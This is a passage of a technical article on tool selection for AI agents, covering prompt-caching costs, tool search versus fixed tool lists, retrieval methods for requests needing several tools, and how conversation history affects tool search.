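On Fable 5.2, storing the definitions once costs $0.21 and reading them 23 times costs $0.10. If the user takes a break long enough for the stored copy to expire, storing the definitions again on the next request costs another $0.21.

In every row, the 21,300 tokens are still in the context at each step. Anthropic's *Manage tool context* makes this point and recommends caching for large, fixed lists, and tool search when the agent doesn't need most of the tools at each turn.

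Measured savings from caching are close to what the prices imply. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, ran 40 research sessions per setting with a fixed prompt of 10,000 tokens. At the best setting for each model, caching lowered the cost by 41% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46% with GPT-4o and about 80% with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The wait for the first token fell by 6% to 31%. With a prompt of 50,000 tokens, about the size of the five servers' definitions, the wait with GPT-4o fell from 4.3 seconds to 1.7 seconds.

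### When a shortlist breaks the cache

Shortlists cause trouble because the text must match exactly. If the application ranks the tools again at each step and puts a new list at the front of the context, the provider can't reuse anything after it, including the whole conversation.

On GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the 100 definitions from the cache costs $0.00043 per request. Five new definitions at full price cost about half that, $0.00021, but the instructions and conversation after them are then also charged at full price, ten times the cached price. Once these exceed about 1,200 tokens, the changing shortlist costs more than the full list. Most agent sessions pass that length almost immediately.

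Adding new definitions at the end of the context avoids this. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* describes how its tool search does so, leaving the text at the front unchanged. Arcade and Microsoft achieve the same effect by giving the agent a few fixed tools and returning the definitions it finds as ordinary results. Since September 2026, a beta feature for some Claude models has also let developers add a tool partway through a conversation. Without one of these methods, a shortlist may improve the model's choices but still increase the cost.

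### Fewer tokens do not mean a smaller bill

*Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) compared actual bills from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with and without programs that shorten what tools return. Each version ran 712 times over the same 103 tasks. The program that cut the most removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool results, but the bill rose by 6.8% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 11.3%). Across 100 tasks, the correlation between the share of tokens removed and the change in the bill was 0.15, not distinguishable from zero.

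Tool results made up 3.3% of the cost, so cutting 38.4% of them could save at most about 1.3%. With the shortened results, the agent also took slightly more turns, an average of 4.69 instead of 4.46, and each extra turn sends the whole context again. Weinberger and Hozez think the agent sometimes had to search again for what the program had removed.

This experiment did not shorten any tool definitions, so its result doesn't show that they don't matter. The system prompt and the tool definitions together accounted for 74.7% of the cost, partly because the sessions were short. Over 4.5 turns, storing this fixed text accounts for more than three quarters of its cost, and in a longer session the conversation would account for a larger share of the total. The warning about extra turns does carry over, because an agent that has to search for tools takes more of them.

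### Arcade's paired sessions

Partee and colleagues measured both effects together in their October 2026 study. They work for Arcade, which sells the system they tested, and nobody outside the company can rerun the sessions without that system.

They set up test accounts in Gmail, Slack, Google Drive, Salesforce, Jira, Confluence and Zendesk and filled them with invented records. Each workflow ran once with a fixed list of 100 tools and once with Arcade's search over the same 100. The search interface has four definitions totalling 993 tokens. A workflow passed if the agent read the right sources and made the required changes.

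| | Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Code with Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows | 30 | 34 |
| Paired sessions | 327 | 81 |
| Input tokens | −17.2% | −39.6% |
| Total bill | −5.5% | −21.8% |
| Passed with search | 276 | 74 |
| Passed with the fixed list | 273 | 76 |

With the two agents weighted equally, the bill was 13.6% lower with search than with the fixed list (95% confidence interval 7.4% to 18.4%), and it fell in all 14 runs of the test. The agents completed about as many workflows with search as with the fixed list. The bill fell by a much smaller percentage than the number of input tokens because most of the removed text had been read from the cache, at a lower price. Codex took 87% of its input from the cache with the fixed list and 85% with search.

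The Claude Code figure overstates the saving from search alone. In those runs, Arcade's system also replaced tool results larger than 14 KB with short digests in the conversation, while the fixed-list setup did not. On the 13 workflows that return large or mixed-size results, the bill fell by 40% in one group and 14% in the other, compared with 7.9% on the remaining 21. Claude Code also seldom had to search, because the tools found in an earlier session were usually still listed. The Codex result is the cleaner test of search, and its interval runs from a 12.0% saving to a 1.3% increase.

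The effect of search on input depends mostly on how often the agent uses it. Codex sessions with a single search used 28.2% less input at the median than with the fixed list. Sessions with three searches used 32.3% more, and those with four or more used 43.8% more. Sessions that need several searches may also go wrong in other ways, so the searches may not account for the whole increase. On 14 short lookups with catalogues of 8 to 37 tools, search raised input by 22.0%.

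Codex's first search returned every tool the workflow required in 304 of the 327 sessions. In the other 23, it missed tools for 24 required calls. Thirteen of the missed tools never appeared in any search result, and ten appeared in later searches, after the agent described a step it had left out of its first request. Partee and colleagues attribute only one miss to the ranking. The remedy for the other misses is to have the agent list all the steps of its task before it searches.

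However, the search covered only 100 tools in these sessions. On ToolRet's much larger catalogue, the same system put every required tool in its top ten for only 45.2% of requests. Ranking errors would probably make up a larger share of the misses if the agent searched the full catalogue.

### The break-even size

To estimate costs beyond these workflows, Partee and colleagues modelled a session with three user messages and eight tool calls per message. They assumed 0.12 searches per tool call, the rate they saw in 30 days of production use. Across nine language models, they predict that search lowers the input cost by 18% to 21% compared with a fixed list of 100 tools. In their model, the fixed list is cheaper if it has fewer than about 25 to 28 tools, or if the agent searches more than about 0.63 times per tool call.

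The prediction assumes that the agent's software keeps large results out of the conversation, so a call adds 2,909 tokens on average instead of 14,319. At GPT-5.6 Luna's prices, the results of such a session cost about $0.03 and the 100 definitions cost $0.015, about a third of the combined cost. With full-size results, the definitions' share is only about 9%. Partee and colleagues likewise find that the percentage saved is about a third as large if every result stays in the conversation.

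The modelled session includes about three searches, but the real Codex sessions with three searches used more input than the fixed list. The real sessions were probably shorter, so they had fewer requests in which to make up for the extra input from searching. The break-even size should therefore be higher for short tasks.

It should also be lower for long definitions. At Arcade's average length, 25 tools take up about 5,300 tokens, as many as about seven tools from the GitHub server or three from the Slack server. Under the model, search saves almost no money for the customers Arcade describes, whose median list starts with 30 tools. Its benefit to them is that the agent can reach the other 8,200 tools.

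### One vector lookup against one model call

A vector lookup takes milliseconds. *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (2026) measured a median of 3.7 milliseconds to rank 199 tools and 4.6 milliseconds to rank 2,413. In *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), a lookup took 15 to 17 milliseconds on a busy server, while the median model call in the same runs took 0.4 to 1.1 seconds, about 25 to 70 times as long. This lookup searched notes about earlier tool use, but the computation is the same as for searching tools. Nearly all of the lookup time went into turning the request into a vector.

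Some selectors use a model call to prepare the search, for instance by splitting the request into parts. Zhang measured a median of 5.7 seconds for this step on one benchmark and 15.7 seconds on another, including the time spent waiting for the provider. The call used only 221 and 580 tokens respectively, so it cost little money.

If the agent decides when to search, the extra call has to read the whole conversation. With GPT-5.6 Luna and 50,000 tokens already in the cache, reading them costs $0.0010, writing a 100-token query costs $0.0001, and storing the five returned definitions costs $0.0003. The total is about $0.0014, roughly the cost of reading the 100 definitions from the cache three times. A lookup on the developer's own machine has no token charge.

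At Arcade, ranking takes a median of 131 milliseconds, about half of it for the cross-encoder, while a complete search call takes about 1.4 seconds. The model also needs time to write the query and read the answer, so faster ranking would hardly shorten the wait. An application can avoid the extra call by running the lookup itself before each step, provided it adds the new definitions at the end of the context so that the cached text stays unchanged.

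## Requests that need several tools at once

A fast lookup is of little use if its shortlist leaves out a tool the request needs, and this happens most often when the request needs several. Sometimes the user wants several things. *Tools Are Not Islands* (Hong, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for flights to Tokyo, a hotel, the weather and a currency conversion. Most of the message is about the flight, so a vector search ranks three flight tools first and the hotel tool fourth. A shortlist of four therefore contains two unnecessary flight tools and nothing for the weather or the currency.

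In other cases the user wants one thing that takes several calls. *In-N-Out* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2025) gives the example of a request to follow every electronic dance artist on Spotify with at least 1,000 followers. The tool that follows an artist requires an access token and the artist's identifier, which only earlier calls can supply. The request doesn't mention logging in, so the login tool's description may share no words with it.

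*LIBRA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked where such prerequisite tools rank in a vector search. When a user wanted to move an alarm, the tool for changing alarms ranked first and the phone's login tool ranked 28th. When a user wanted a property of a molecule, the right calculator ranked first, but the converter that prepares the molecule's notation for it ranked 169th. A better embedding model might not help, because logging in isn't similar to moving an alarm.

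Such dependencies also occur outside Arcade's toolkits. In *ParaAgent* (2026), language models compared pairs from a library of 50,011 tools and marked 43,087 links in which one tool needs a value or state that another produces.

### How completeness falls

Zhang begins the October 2026 comparison of retrieval methods with ToolRet, a benchmark by Shi and colleagues whose released data contain 7,961 requests, and groups the requests by the number of tools they require. Each search covers only the tools from the request's source dataset, so the scores cannot be compared with those from searches of the whole catalogue. The table gives completeness at 10 as a percentage.

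| Method | One tool (4,402 requests) | Two (1,937) | Three (1,089) | Four or more (533) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base, an embedding model | 67.2 | 42.6 | 16.9 | 12.9 | 50.7 |
| e5-base, an embedding model | 63.5 | 40.5 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 48.1 |
| COLT's embedding model, fine-tuned on tool data | 64.2 | 52.5 | 23.4 | 12.9 | 52.3 |
| Language model splits the request | 66.4 | 45.0 | 23.3 | 16.9 | 52.0 |
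| Dependency graph | 58.3 | 25.5 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 40.2 |

Completeness is 58% to 67% when a request needs one tool and 8% to 17% when it needs four or more. It falls partly because the retriever must find every tool the request needs. For requests that need three tools, bge-base has a recall at 10 of 46.8%, so if its misses were independent, it would find all three for about 10% of requests ($0.468^3$). It actually does so for 16.9%, because its misses are concentrated in the harder requests.

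The ranking of the methods also changes with the number of tools a request needs. The general model bge-base does best when one tool is enough, but COLT's model and the split requests do better when the request needs two or three. The overall score doesn't show this because 55% of the requests need one tool. COLT's lead comes partly from its model's training on ToolBench, which supplies some of ToolRet's requests. Without those requests, its lead over bge-base on requests that need several tools shrinks from 7.4 points to 3.0.

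### Splitting the request

Zhang, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Plan or Retrieve First?*, a study from Apple, found a similar reversal on 46,984 web interfaces from ToolBench. They compared searching on the user's own words with a plan-first method that resembles ToolDreamer. In the plan-first method, a language model invents ideal tools for the request, and a vector search finds the real tools closest to each.

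For requests that one service could handle, searching with the user's words had a recall at 5 of 37.2%, against 28.9% for planning first. For requests that needed several services from one category, planning first had the higher recall, 18.8% against 14.3%. It also led by 1.2 points on requests that crossed categories, but that difference was within the noise. Even the single-service requests required 5.2 interfaces on average, so the advantage of planning seems to depend more on how many subjects a request covers than on how many calls it takes.

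Planning makes the search worse when the request already contains the tool's name. A request for programming memes from Reddit nearly matches the title of the right tool, but the model invented the more general `reddit_api_client`, and the search missed the right one. Planning helps when the request mixes subjects, as in a surprise proposal that called for romantic lines and an Instagram download. The model invented one tool for each, and the search found both.

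Planning before the search takes an extra model call, which increased the token count by 75% to 104%. On requests that needed several services from one category, a direct search that returned ten tools found about as large a share of the required tools as planning first and returning five. A longer list can therefore provide most of the benefit of planning without the extra call, as long as the model can handle ten definitions. When the search found none of the required tools for these requests, the model refused to go ahead 47% of the time after a direct search and 27% of the time after planning, probably because planning made the wrong tools look more plausible.

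### Six structures on chained requests

The rest of Zhang's comparison uses requests that nearly always need several tools. AppWorld provides 345 requests over 456 tools. Two software developers working with Lee and colleagues had labelled which tools can supply each input, so the required sets include the prerequisites. These sets contain 2 to 12 tools, with a median of six. MCP-Bench provides 103 tasks over 257 tools from real MCP servers. Its required sets come from the plans behind the tasks, and other sets might also work.

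Flat search is plain BM25 or vector search. Request splitting adds one model call that breaks the request into parts, including unstated steps such as looking up an item before acting on it. The system searches for each part and merges the result lists by taking one tool from each in turn.

Server-then-tool matching comes from MCP-Zero, in which the model names a server and an operation. The model normally requests tools one at a time during a task, but here it had to name all the tools it needed in one call and was given only the names of the apps. The method's lists never held more than 12 tools on AppWorld, so its score at 16 tools understates what it can do.

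The dependency-graph method, Graph-of-Skills, draws a link wherever one tool's output fits another's input. It then uses personalized PageRank, which starts with scores $\mathbf{s}$ for tools that resemble the request and repeatedly passes part of each score along the links until the result $\mathbf{r}$ settles:

$$\mathbf{r} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} + \alpha W \mathbf{r}$$

Here $W$ divides each tool's score among its neighbours, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the score is passed on. A login tool can therefore rank higher because the tools that need it match the request.

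*AnyTool* (Du, Wei and Zhang, 2024) introduced the hierarchical method. A language-model agent at the top picks categories and creates an agent for each one. These agents pick groups of tools and create further agents, which read the individual definitions and add promising tools to a shared pool. The search ends when a model judges that the pool can solve the request, or when the pool reaches 64 tools. In Zhang's test the hierarchy had fewer levels, because AppWorld and MCP-Bench have no categories above apps and servers.

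COLT, the trained set-level method, first fine-tunes an embedding model on requests with known tools. It then links each request to its tools and to a "scene" that represents the whole set, and repeatedly averages the vectors of linked items, so tools that work together influence each other's vectors during training. When a new request arrives, COLT ranks tools by similarity, much as a flat search does, without calling a language model.

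| Method | AppWorld, completeness at 16 | AppWorld, recall at 16 | MCP-Bench, completeness at 16 | Model calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 18.8% | 12.6% | 0 |
| bge-base | 2.0% | 19.0% | 27.2% | 0 |
| e5-base | 6.4% | 33.6% | 33.0% | 0 |
| Request splitting with bge-base | 3.5% | 41.7% | 35.9% | 1 |
| MCP-Zero | 0% | 23.4% | 24.3% | 1 |
| Graph-of-Skills | 9.6% | 36.6% | 24.3% | 0 |
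| AnyTool | 30.1% | 75.7% | 39.8% | 31 and 38 |
| COLT | 32.8% | 70.2% | 58.3% | 0 |

Splitting the request more than doubled bge-base's recall on AppWorld but hardly raised its completeness, because it still almost always missed at least one of the six or so tools needed.

The embedding models in this test are small, and larger ones score higher on ToolRet, so the low scores for flat search and the methods built on it are not the best these methods can do. Zhang also did not test giving the model the full list of tools, although the two catalogues, at 65,000 and 59,000 tokens, would have fitted in its context.

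### Labelled requests or model calls

Only COLT and AnyTool completed more than 10% of the AppWorld requests, and the difference between them is too small to distinguish from noise. COLT needed 90 labelled requests to train the model and another 57 to choose its best version. AnyTool needed no examples, but a median request took 31 model calls, about 100,000 tokens and about 300 seconds. That is more than it takes to read the whole AppWorld catalogue once, so a hierarchy like AnyTool's makes more sense for catalogues that do not fit in the context.

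COLT's results depend on how closely new requests resemble its training examples. It completed 58.9% of AppWorld's normal test requests but 17.1% of the harder challenge set. AnyTool's scores were 42.6% and 22.7%.

The two also miss different tools. COLT ranked 58% of the tools missing from its top 16 on AppWorld, and 90% on MCP-Bench, between 17th and 50th. A longer shortlist, or a second model that reranks the top 50, could recover many of them.

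AnyTool tends to find the tool that the request names and stop before collecting that tool's prerequisites. This was the main cause of failure for 162 of its 241 incomplete AppWorld requests. It usually had room for more tools, since 258 of its 345 pools contained fewer than 16. The model that decides when to stop apparently checks whether the tools fit the request, but not where each input would come from.

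In the original AnyTool, if the agent fails to solve the request, the search resumes with the reason for the failure and can add the missing tools. This test did not use that step. When Du and colleagues removed it, the pass rate fell from 58.9% to 19.6% on one part of ToolBench and from 63.2% to 15.8% on another. The full system would probably do better than 30.1% on AppWorld but make still more calls.

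The result may also depend on the model, which was DeepSeek-V3.2 in every test. Zhang cites another benchmark in which replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.1 lowered task success by 37.6 points when the agent had to find tools through a hierarchy, and by 11.9 points when it saw every tool.

Zhang tested task success using COLT's top 16 tools. The agent completed all 21 tasks for which this shortlist included every required tool, but only 2 of the other 39. An incomplete shortlist also wastes effort. Over the 60 tasks, the agent took a median of 32 steps with COLT's tools, compared with 19 when it had exactly the required ones, and read about twice as many prompt tokens. It also tried to call a tool outside its list in 30 runs, compared with 8.

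### Finding out which tool feeds which

Graph-of-Skills uses a dependency graph, which could supply the prerequisites that AnyTool misses, but it did poorly, partly because its links were unreliable. The tools in MCP-Bench don't declare what they return, so the automatic rule for linking tools found no links there, and a language model had to guess them. On AppWorld, the links that a language model added lowered recall at 16 from 47.4% to 36.6%.

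Lee and colleagues measured how much correct links between tools would help. In their test, the system starts with a known tool and a missing input and must find the tool that supplies that input, which is easier than starting from the user's request. Vector search ranked the right tool first in 51.8% of 3,801 AppWorld cases. Moving the linked tools to the front raised that to 75.4% with the developers' links and to 64.6% with links predicted by a fine-tuned model.

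General models were bad at finding links between tools. GPT-4.1 was given the documentation of two tools and had to decide whether an output of one would fit an input of the other reliably, sometimes or never. It was right for 47.7% of the AppWorld pairs, where guessing would give 33%. After training on labels from a different benchmark, Qwen2.5-32B reached 66.3%.

They then added predicted prerequisites to the tool descriptions in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 50% to 60% on the 50 airline tasks, a gain of five tasks, and from 60.9% to 62.6% on retail tasks. In one case the agent had used the flight's departure date as a passenger's date of birth. With the new description, it looked up the actual date of birth first.

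LIBRA tests whether one tool depends on another by running them. A language model reads each tool's documentation and proposes sample calls. LIBRA runs one tool in a sandbox and passes its output to another. It then restores the sandbox and repeats the second call with a made-up value, or without the value if it is optional. If the call works with the real output and fails without it, LIBRA records a dependency. Some dependencies involve no shared value, such as when one tool must create a file before another can read it. To test for these, LIBRA makes the same call to the second tool before and after running the first.

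At search time, LIBRA follows each link one step back from the tools that match the request. If $C(u)$ is the set of matching tools that need tool $u$, and $s$ is a tool's similarity to the request, the new score of $u$ is

$$s'(u) = \max\left(s(u),\; \frac{s(u) + \sum_{t \in C(u)} s(t)}{1 + |C(u)|}\right)$$

If `login` scores 0.60 and the alarm tool that needs it scores 0.90, `login` rises to 0.75. On AppWorld, this adjustment raised recall at 15 from 28.7% to 40.7%. The best earlier method, which inferred links from documentation without running anything, reached 36.3%, so the sandbox added 4.4 points. On a set of scientific tools, recall at 10 rose from 84.1% to 91.1%.

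LIBRA recovered only 18.3% of the AppWorld tools that the vector search had missed. For 65.1%, the graph had no usable link. For example, looking up a contact returns a phone number that the messaging tool needs, but the system doesn't know in advance which contact to look up, so the trial call returns nothing and the system records no link. The method also requires a sandbox that it can reset, which a company may not have for its live services.

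Even a good graph may work better as a guide for a model than as the ranking itself. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026) compared two ways of scoring possible calls on the same fixed graph, a language model and personalized PageRank. The language model did better in all six settings, by 8.3 points on average. It had access to the actual arguments, which the graph's links don't record.

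### Scoring whole sets

COLT learns from sets but still ranks tools one at a time. HYSET, the method of Hong and colleagues, scores each candidate set as a unit. For a request $x$ and a set $E$ of $m$ tools, the score is

$$F(x, E) = \sum_{a<b} \mathbf{z}_a^\top M_m \mathbf{z}_b + F_{\text{align}}(x, E)$$

Each tool has a learned vector $\mathbf{z}$. The sum measures how well each pair of tools in the set goes together, and the other term measures how well the set matches the request. The matrix $M_m$ depends on the size of the set because how often two tools appear together can vary with set size. In ToolBench, a weather tool and a currency tool appear together in 0.4% of two-tool sets but 23% of four-tool sets.

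Scoring every possible set would take too long, so HYSET first picks 20 tools, 15 that are similar to the request and five that go well with those. It then scores all 21,699 sets of up to five tools from these 20. The whole selection takes about 12 milliseconds. In the Tokyo example, a second flight tool adds little to a set that already has one, so the weather and currency tools can still be selected.

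On ToolBench, HYSET's completeness at 5 was 77.6%, compared with 69.0% for COLT and 70.0% for ToolGen, a language model that writes out tool identifiers. An agent passed 69.7% of tasks with the tools HYSET chose and 62.3% with ToolGen's. But HYSET had also trained on whether agents succeeded with the sets it chose. When ToolGen received the same feedback, its pass rate rose to 66.9% and its completeness to 70.9%, which left HYSET ahead by 2.8 points in pass rate and 6.7 points in completeness.

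Zhang ran a simplified HYSET without that feedback, and it completed none of the AppWorld requests and 3.9% of the MCP-Bench tasks. A shortage of training data is a better explanation than the missing feedback, since removing the feedback lowered HYSET's completeness on ToolBench by only half a point. ToolBench had about 200,000 labelled requests, while AppWorld had 90, far too few to learn a separate vector for each of 456 tools. COLT did much better with the same 90 examples, perhaps because it also fine-tunes the embedding model that encodes the requests.

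### Searching again after each result

All of these methods try to find the complete set of tools before the agent makes its first call. An agent can also search as it goes, using each result to work out which tools it still needs. Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026), in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, give an example in which the user supplies a shipment number and asks when a refund was completed. The agent has to go from the shipment to the order, then to the return request, an internal review, the refund and its completion time. The tools for the later steps have little in common with the original question.

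The BRIA system describes each missing capability by its goal, available inputs, required output and subject area, and searches with that description. When several tools look suitable, BRIA tries each in a separate branch. The agent then compares the results and keeps only the useful ones in its context.

BRIA was tested on a catalogue of 1,897 tools, with 75 tasks from each of two benchmarks. PlanBench-XL consists of retail tasks that need long chains of tool calls, and a task counts as solved only if the agent calls all the required tools correctly and gives the right answer. MCP-Atlas uses real servers and scores the share of correct claims in the answer.

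| Method | PlanBench-XL, GPT-6 Luna | PlanBench-XL, Gemini 3.8 Flash | MCP-Atlas, GPT-6 Luna | MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, 50 tools | 0% | 0% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| One search, 500 tools | 18.7% | 30.7% | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| MCP-Zero, repeated searches | 18.7% | 37.3% | 60.5% | 75.4% |
| BRIA | 22.7% | 37.3% | 62.4% | 89.8% |
| Exactly the required tools | 76.0% | 100% | 66.5% | 72.2% |

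A single search for 50 tools never found a complete chain on PlanBench-XL. Repeated searching did much better, but BRIA led MCP-Zero by three tasks out of 75 with GPT-6 Luna and had no lead with Gemini. Its clearer advantage was that it used less than half as many input tokens. BRIA's branches contributed little to accuracy on these chains. A version that kept the results of every branch did as well or slightly better. On MCP-Atlas, that version scored 2 to 7 points lower than BRIA.

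Finding the tools remains the main obstacle. Of the 327 PlanBench-XL tasks, run with GPT-6 Luna, BRIA found a complete chain of tools for only 83, and MCP-Zero for 68. BRIA solved 81.9% of those 83 tasks. When a single search returned 500 tools, the agent solved only 53.3% of the tasks for which it had a complete chain, presumably because it also had hundreds of irrelevant tools to choose from.

Trying tools out is safe when they only read data, and the MCP-Atlas test was limited to such tools. An agent that tries `cancel_order` in one branch and `cancel_meeting` in another can discard the results from its context, but both cancellations will still have happened.

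## Adding the conversation to the search

An agent seldom needs to try both cancellations, because the conversation usually shows which one the user means. But that information is hard to include in a search that reduces its whole input to one vector. Agents in general also find follow-up requests difficult. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine language models on dialogues that open with a deliberately incomplete request, followed by two more that depend on what came before. Every model did worse on the follow-ups than on the first request. The best agent resolved 69.6% of single requests but only 39.8% of whole dialogues.

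### What earlier messages do to the vector

In the running example, the assistant has found Tuesday's order and emailed the receipt, and the user now types "now cancel it". Each vector has four entries, which stand for orders, meetings, email and cancelling. The four tools have the vectors `find_order` (1, 0, 0, 0), `send_email` (0, 0, 1, 0), `cancel_order` (1, 0, 0, 1) and `cancel_meeting` (0, 1, 0, 1). The vector of a longer text is the sum of the vectors of its parts, with each earlier step (its request, call and result) weighted five times as heavily as the last short message. This setup is invented and much simpler than a real embedding model. The table gives the cosines.

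| Text used for the search | Vector | `find_order` | `send_email` | `cancel_order` | `cancel_meeting` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "now cancel it" | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Last two user messages | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All three user messages | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Whole conversation, with calls and results | (5, 0, 5, 1) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
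| "Cancel Tuesday's order" | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.71 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Searching with only the last message leaves the two cancelling tools tied. Searching with the whole conversation separates them easily, but both then rank below the two tools that have already run, so a shortlist of two misses `cancel_order`. Using the three user messages happens to give the right answer here. A window of two messages doesn't, because the order was mentioned one message before the window starts.

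Scoring each message separately would not solve this. In the example, "find Tuesday's order" would match `find_order` perfectly, so the tool that has already run would rank first again. Separate scoring does help when the stored texts are conversations. *Nano-Memory*, which *Training-Free Lexical-Dense Fusion for Conversational-Memory Retrieval* (2026) builds on, found that scoring a stored session by its best-matching turn beats averaging all its turns into one vector.

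Kher and colleagues describe an older method, ProTIP, that subtracts the vectors of tools already chosen so the query represents only the remaining work. This suits a single request that lists several jobs. It would backfire here because subtracting `find_order` and `send_email` from the three user messages leaves (0, 0, 0, 1), the same vector as "now cancel it" alone.

A vector search can use the conversation in four main ways. The application can append the latest turns to the request. A language model can rewrite the request so that it makes sense by itself, as an agent in effect does when it writes its own query for a tool search. The agent can search again after every step, when its latest reasoning or result describes the next need more directly. Developers can also train the embedding model on conversations so that it learns which earlier words matter.

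### Plain history in the ACE-Router test

Yao and colleagues tested the simplest option, adding the unmodified history to the query. Their tasks come from two benchmarks that use real MCP servers. MCP-Universe covers six areas, including navigation, financial analysis and code repository management. The easy version of MCP-Mark has tasks in Notion, GitHub, a database, a browser and a file system.

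The agent in this test has two tools of its own, one that asks the selector to pick a tool from the catalogue and one that runs the selected tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro does the rest of the work with every selector, so a difference in score should come from the choice of tools. The table's scores, which Yao and colleagues label accuracy, measure task success in per cent.

| Embedding model and input | MCP-Universe | of which location navigation | of which repository management | MCP-Mark |
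|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large, query | 40.95 | 46.11 | 38.62 | 26 |
| text-embedding-3-large, query and history | 35.20 | 45.81 | 14.48 | 20 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, query | 40.67 | 44.91 | 34.48 | 26 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, query and history | 43.62 | 52.10 | 33.10 | 32 |

Adding history to the search made OpenAI's large model worse and the small open model better on both benchmarks. Yao and colleagues argue that compressing a long context into a fixed-size vector loses the details that distinguish one state of a task from another. That is consistent with the large model's decline, but it implies that the small model should have declined more, because its vectors have 384 entries and the large model's have 3,072.

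Most of the change for each model comes from one area. The published percentages fit 713 scored items on MCP-Universe, with 145 in repository management and 334 in location navigation. On that count, text-embedding-3-large lost 41 items when it received the history, 35 of them in repository management. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gained 24 items in location navigation and lost a net three elsewhere, for an overall gain of 21.

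On MCP-Mark, each environment's score is a multiple of 10, which suggests about ten tasks per environment and 50 in all. A six-point change in the overall score would then be three tasks. Yao and colleagues report averages over five runs, but such averages would rarely all be multiples of 10, so it is hard to tell how much the scores vary by chance.

One possible explanation is that the two models read different amounts of text. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 drops everything after the first 256 tokens, whereas text-embedding-3-large accepts about 8,000. A listing of files or issues from a code repository can run to thousands of tokens and would dominate the large model's vector. The small model may have read little more than the start of the history, which is the user's original request and states the goal of the whole task. This is a guess, since Yao and colleagues do not state how they joined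 the history to the query or where they cut it.

The same split appeared when they merged the tools of all servers into one pool and when they added distracting tools. Including the original runs, text-embedding-3-large did worse with history in all eight comparisons, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 did better in seven. But these runs reuse the same tasks, so they only show that the split does not depend on the size of the catalogue, and it could still be a quirk of the tasks.

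A newer model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, reached 44.9% on MCP-Universe and 42% on MCP-Mark, higher than either older model scored with or without history. Yao and colleagues do not state which input it received. Their result counts against pasting in the history, but they did not test the more careful methods of searching with a window of recent turns, rewriting the request or using an embedding model trained on conversations.

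### The last message or the whole conversation

Researchers in document search have compared more of the options. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for passages and a language model answers from them. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 110 conversations that trained annotators held with such a system. The conversations averaged 7.7 turns and covered Wikipedia articles, personal finance, government services and cloud software.

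They tried searching with the full conversation, with only the user's messages, with a few turns, and with only the last user message. The last message worked best. Even a few extra turns consistently made the search worse, often because it returned the same passages repeatedly, much as `find_order` comes back in the example. They give no figures for the longer inputs.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Contextual Retrieval for Robust Conversational Search*, found the opposite on two other sets of conversations: TopiOCQA, whose conversations often change topic, and QReCC, whose conversations mostly keep to one. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one right passage was among the first 20 retrieved. GritLM is a language model with about 7 billion parameters that can also produce vectors.

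| Text used for the search | TopiOCQA, BGE-large | TopiOCQA, GritLM | QReCC, BGE-large | QReCC, GritLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current question | 10.7 | 10.9 | 11.1 | 9.2 |
| With the last three exchanges | 33.4 | 53.4 | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| With the whole conversation | 29.3 | 47.7 | 67.4 | 72.8 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4-Turbo | 71.2 | 69.5 | 80.2 | 74.5 |

Searching with the current question alone gave by far the worst results. Using three exchanges worked better than using the whole conversation when the topic kept changing, and about as well when it didn't.

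How often questions depend on earlier ones helps explain why the two findings differ. In *MTRAG*, only 120 of the 675 answerable questions after the first turn do. The other 555 make sense alone, so the history can add little except noise. The annotators also had instructions to ask questions that needed new passages, so a search that returns old ones scores worse. Yang and colleagues' conversations, by contrast, contain many questions that depend on earlier turns, such as one about "the specific region", a place given in the previous answer.

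Tool selection seems to share the harder features of each benchmark. Like the questions in QReCC, "now cancel it" means little without the conversation, and an order record that a tool has just returned contains no request. So the advantage that the last message had in *MTRAG* probably doesn't carry over to agents. Repeated results are probably still a problem, because an agent usually needs a different tool for its next step. Passages and tool definitions also differ in length and style, so none of the figures transfer directly.

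### Rewriting the request

Katsis and colleagues next had a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, rewrite each last message so that it made sense on its own, changing as little as possible. After a question about the chief executive of Apple, "its address?" became "What is the address of Apple Inc?". Recall at 5 rose from 20% to 25% with BM25, from 30% to 37% with the embedding model BGE-base, and from 49% to 52% with Elser, a search model that learns how much weight to give each word. The annotators had used Elser to find passages while they wrote the conversations, so the comparison may favour it.

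Even with rewritten queries, Elser's recall at 5 was 89% for the first question of a conversation but 47% for later ones. It was 42% for the later questions that depend on context.

Thirty-eight teams competed on this benchmark in 2026, and the best systems all rewrote the query. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Meng and Ilvovsky, 2026) describes the system that came third and reports the effect of each step on the training conversations. Searching with the last message alone gave an nDCG at 5 of 0.351. Using the organisers' rewrites gave 0.394, and using the team's own rewrites, written by GPT-5.2, gave 0.414. Meng and Ilvovsky recommend keeping the user's original message alongside the rewrite, although this added only 0.0006 to the search score. Rewriting the message as a list of keywords or as an invented passage made the search worse.

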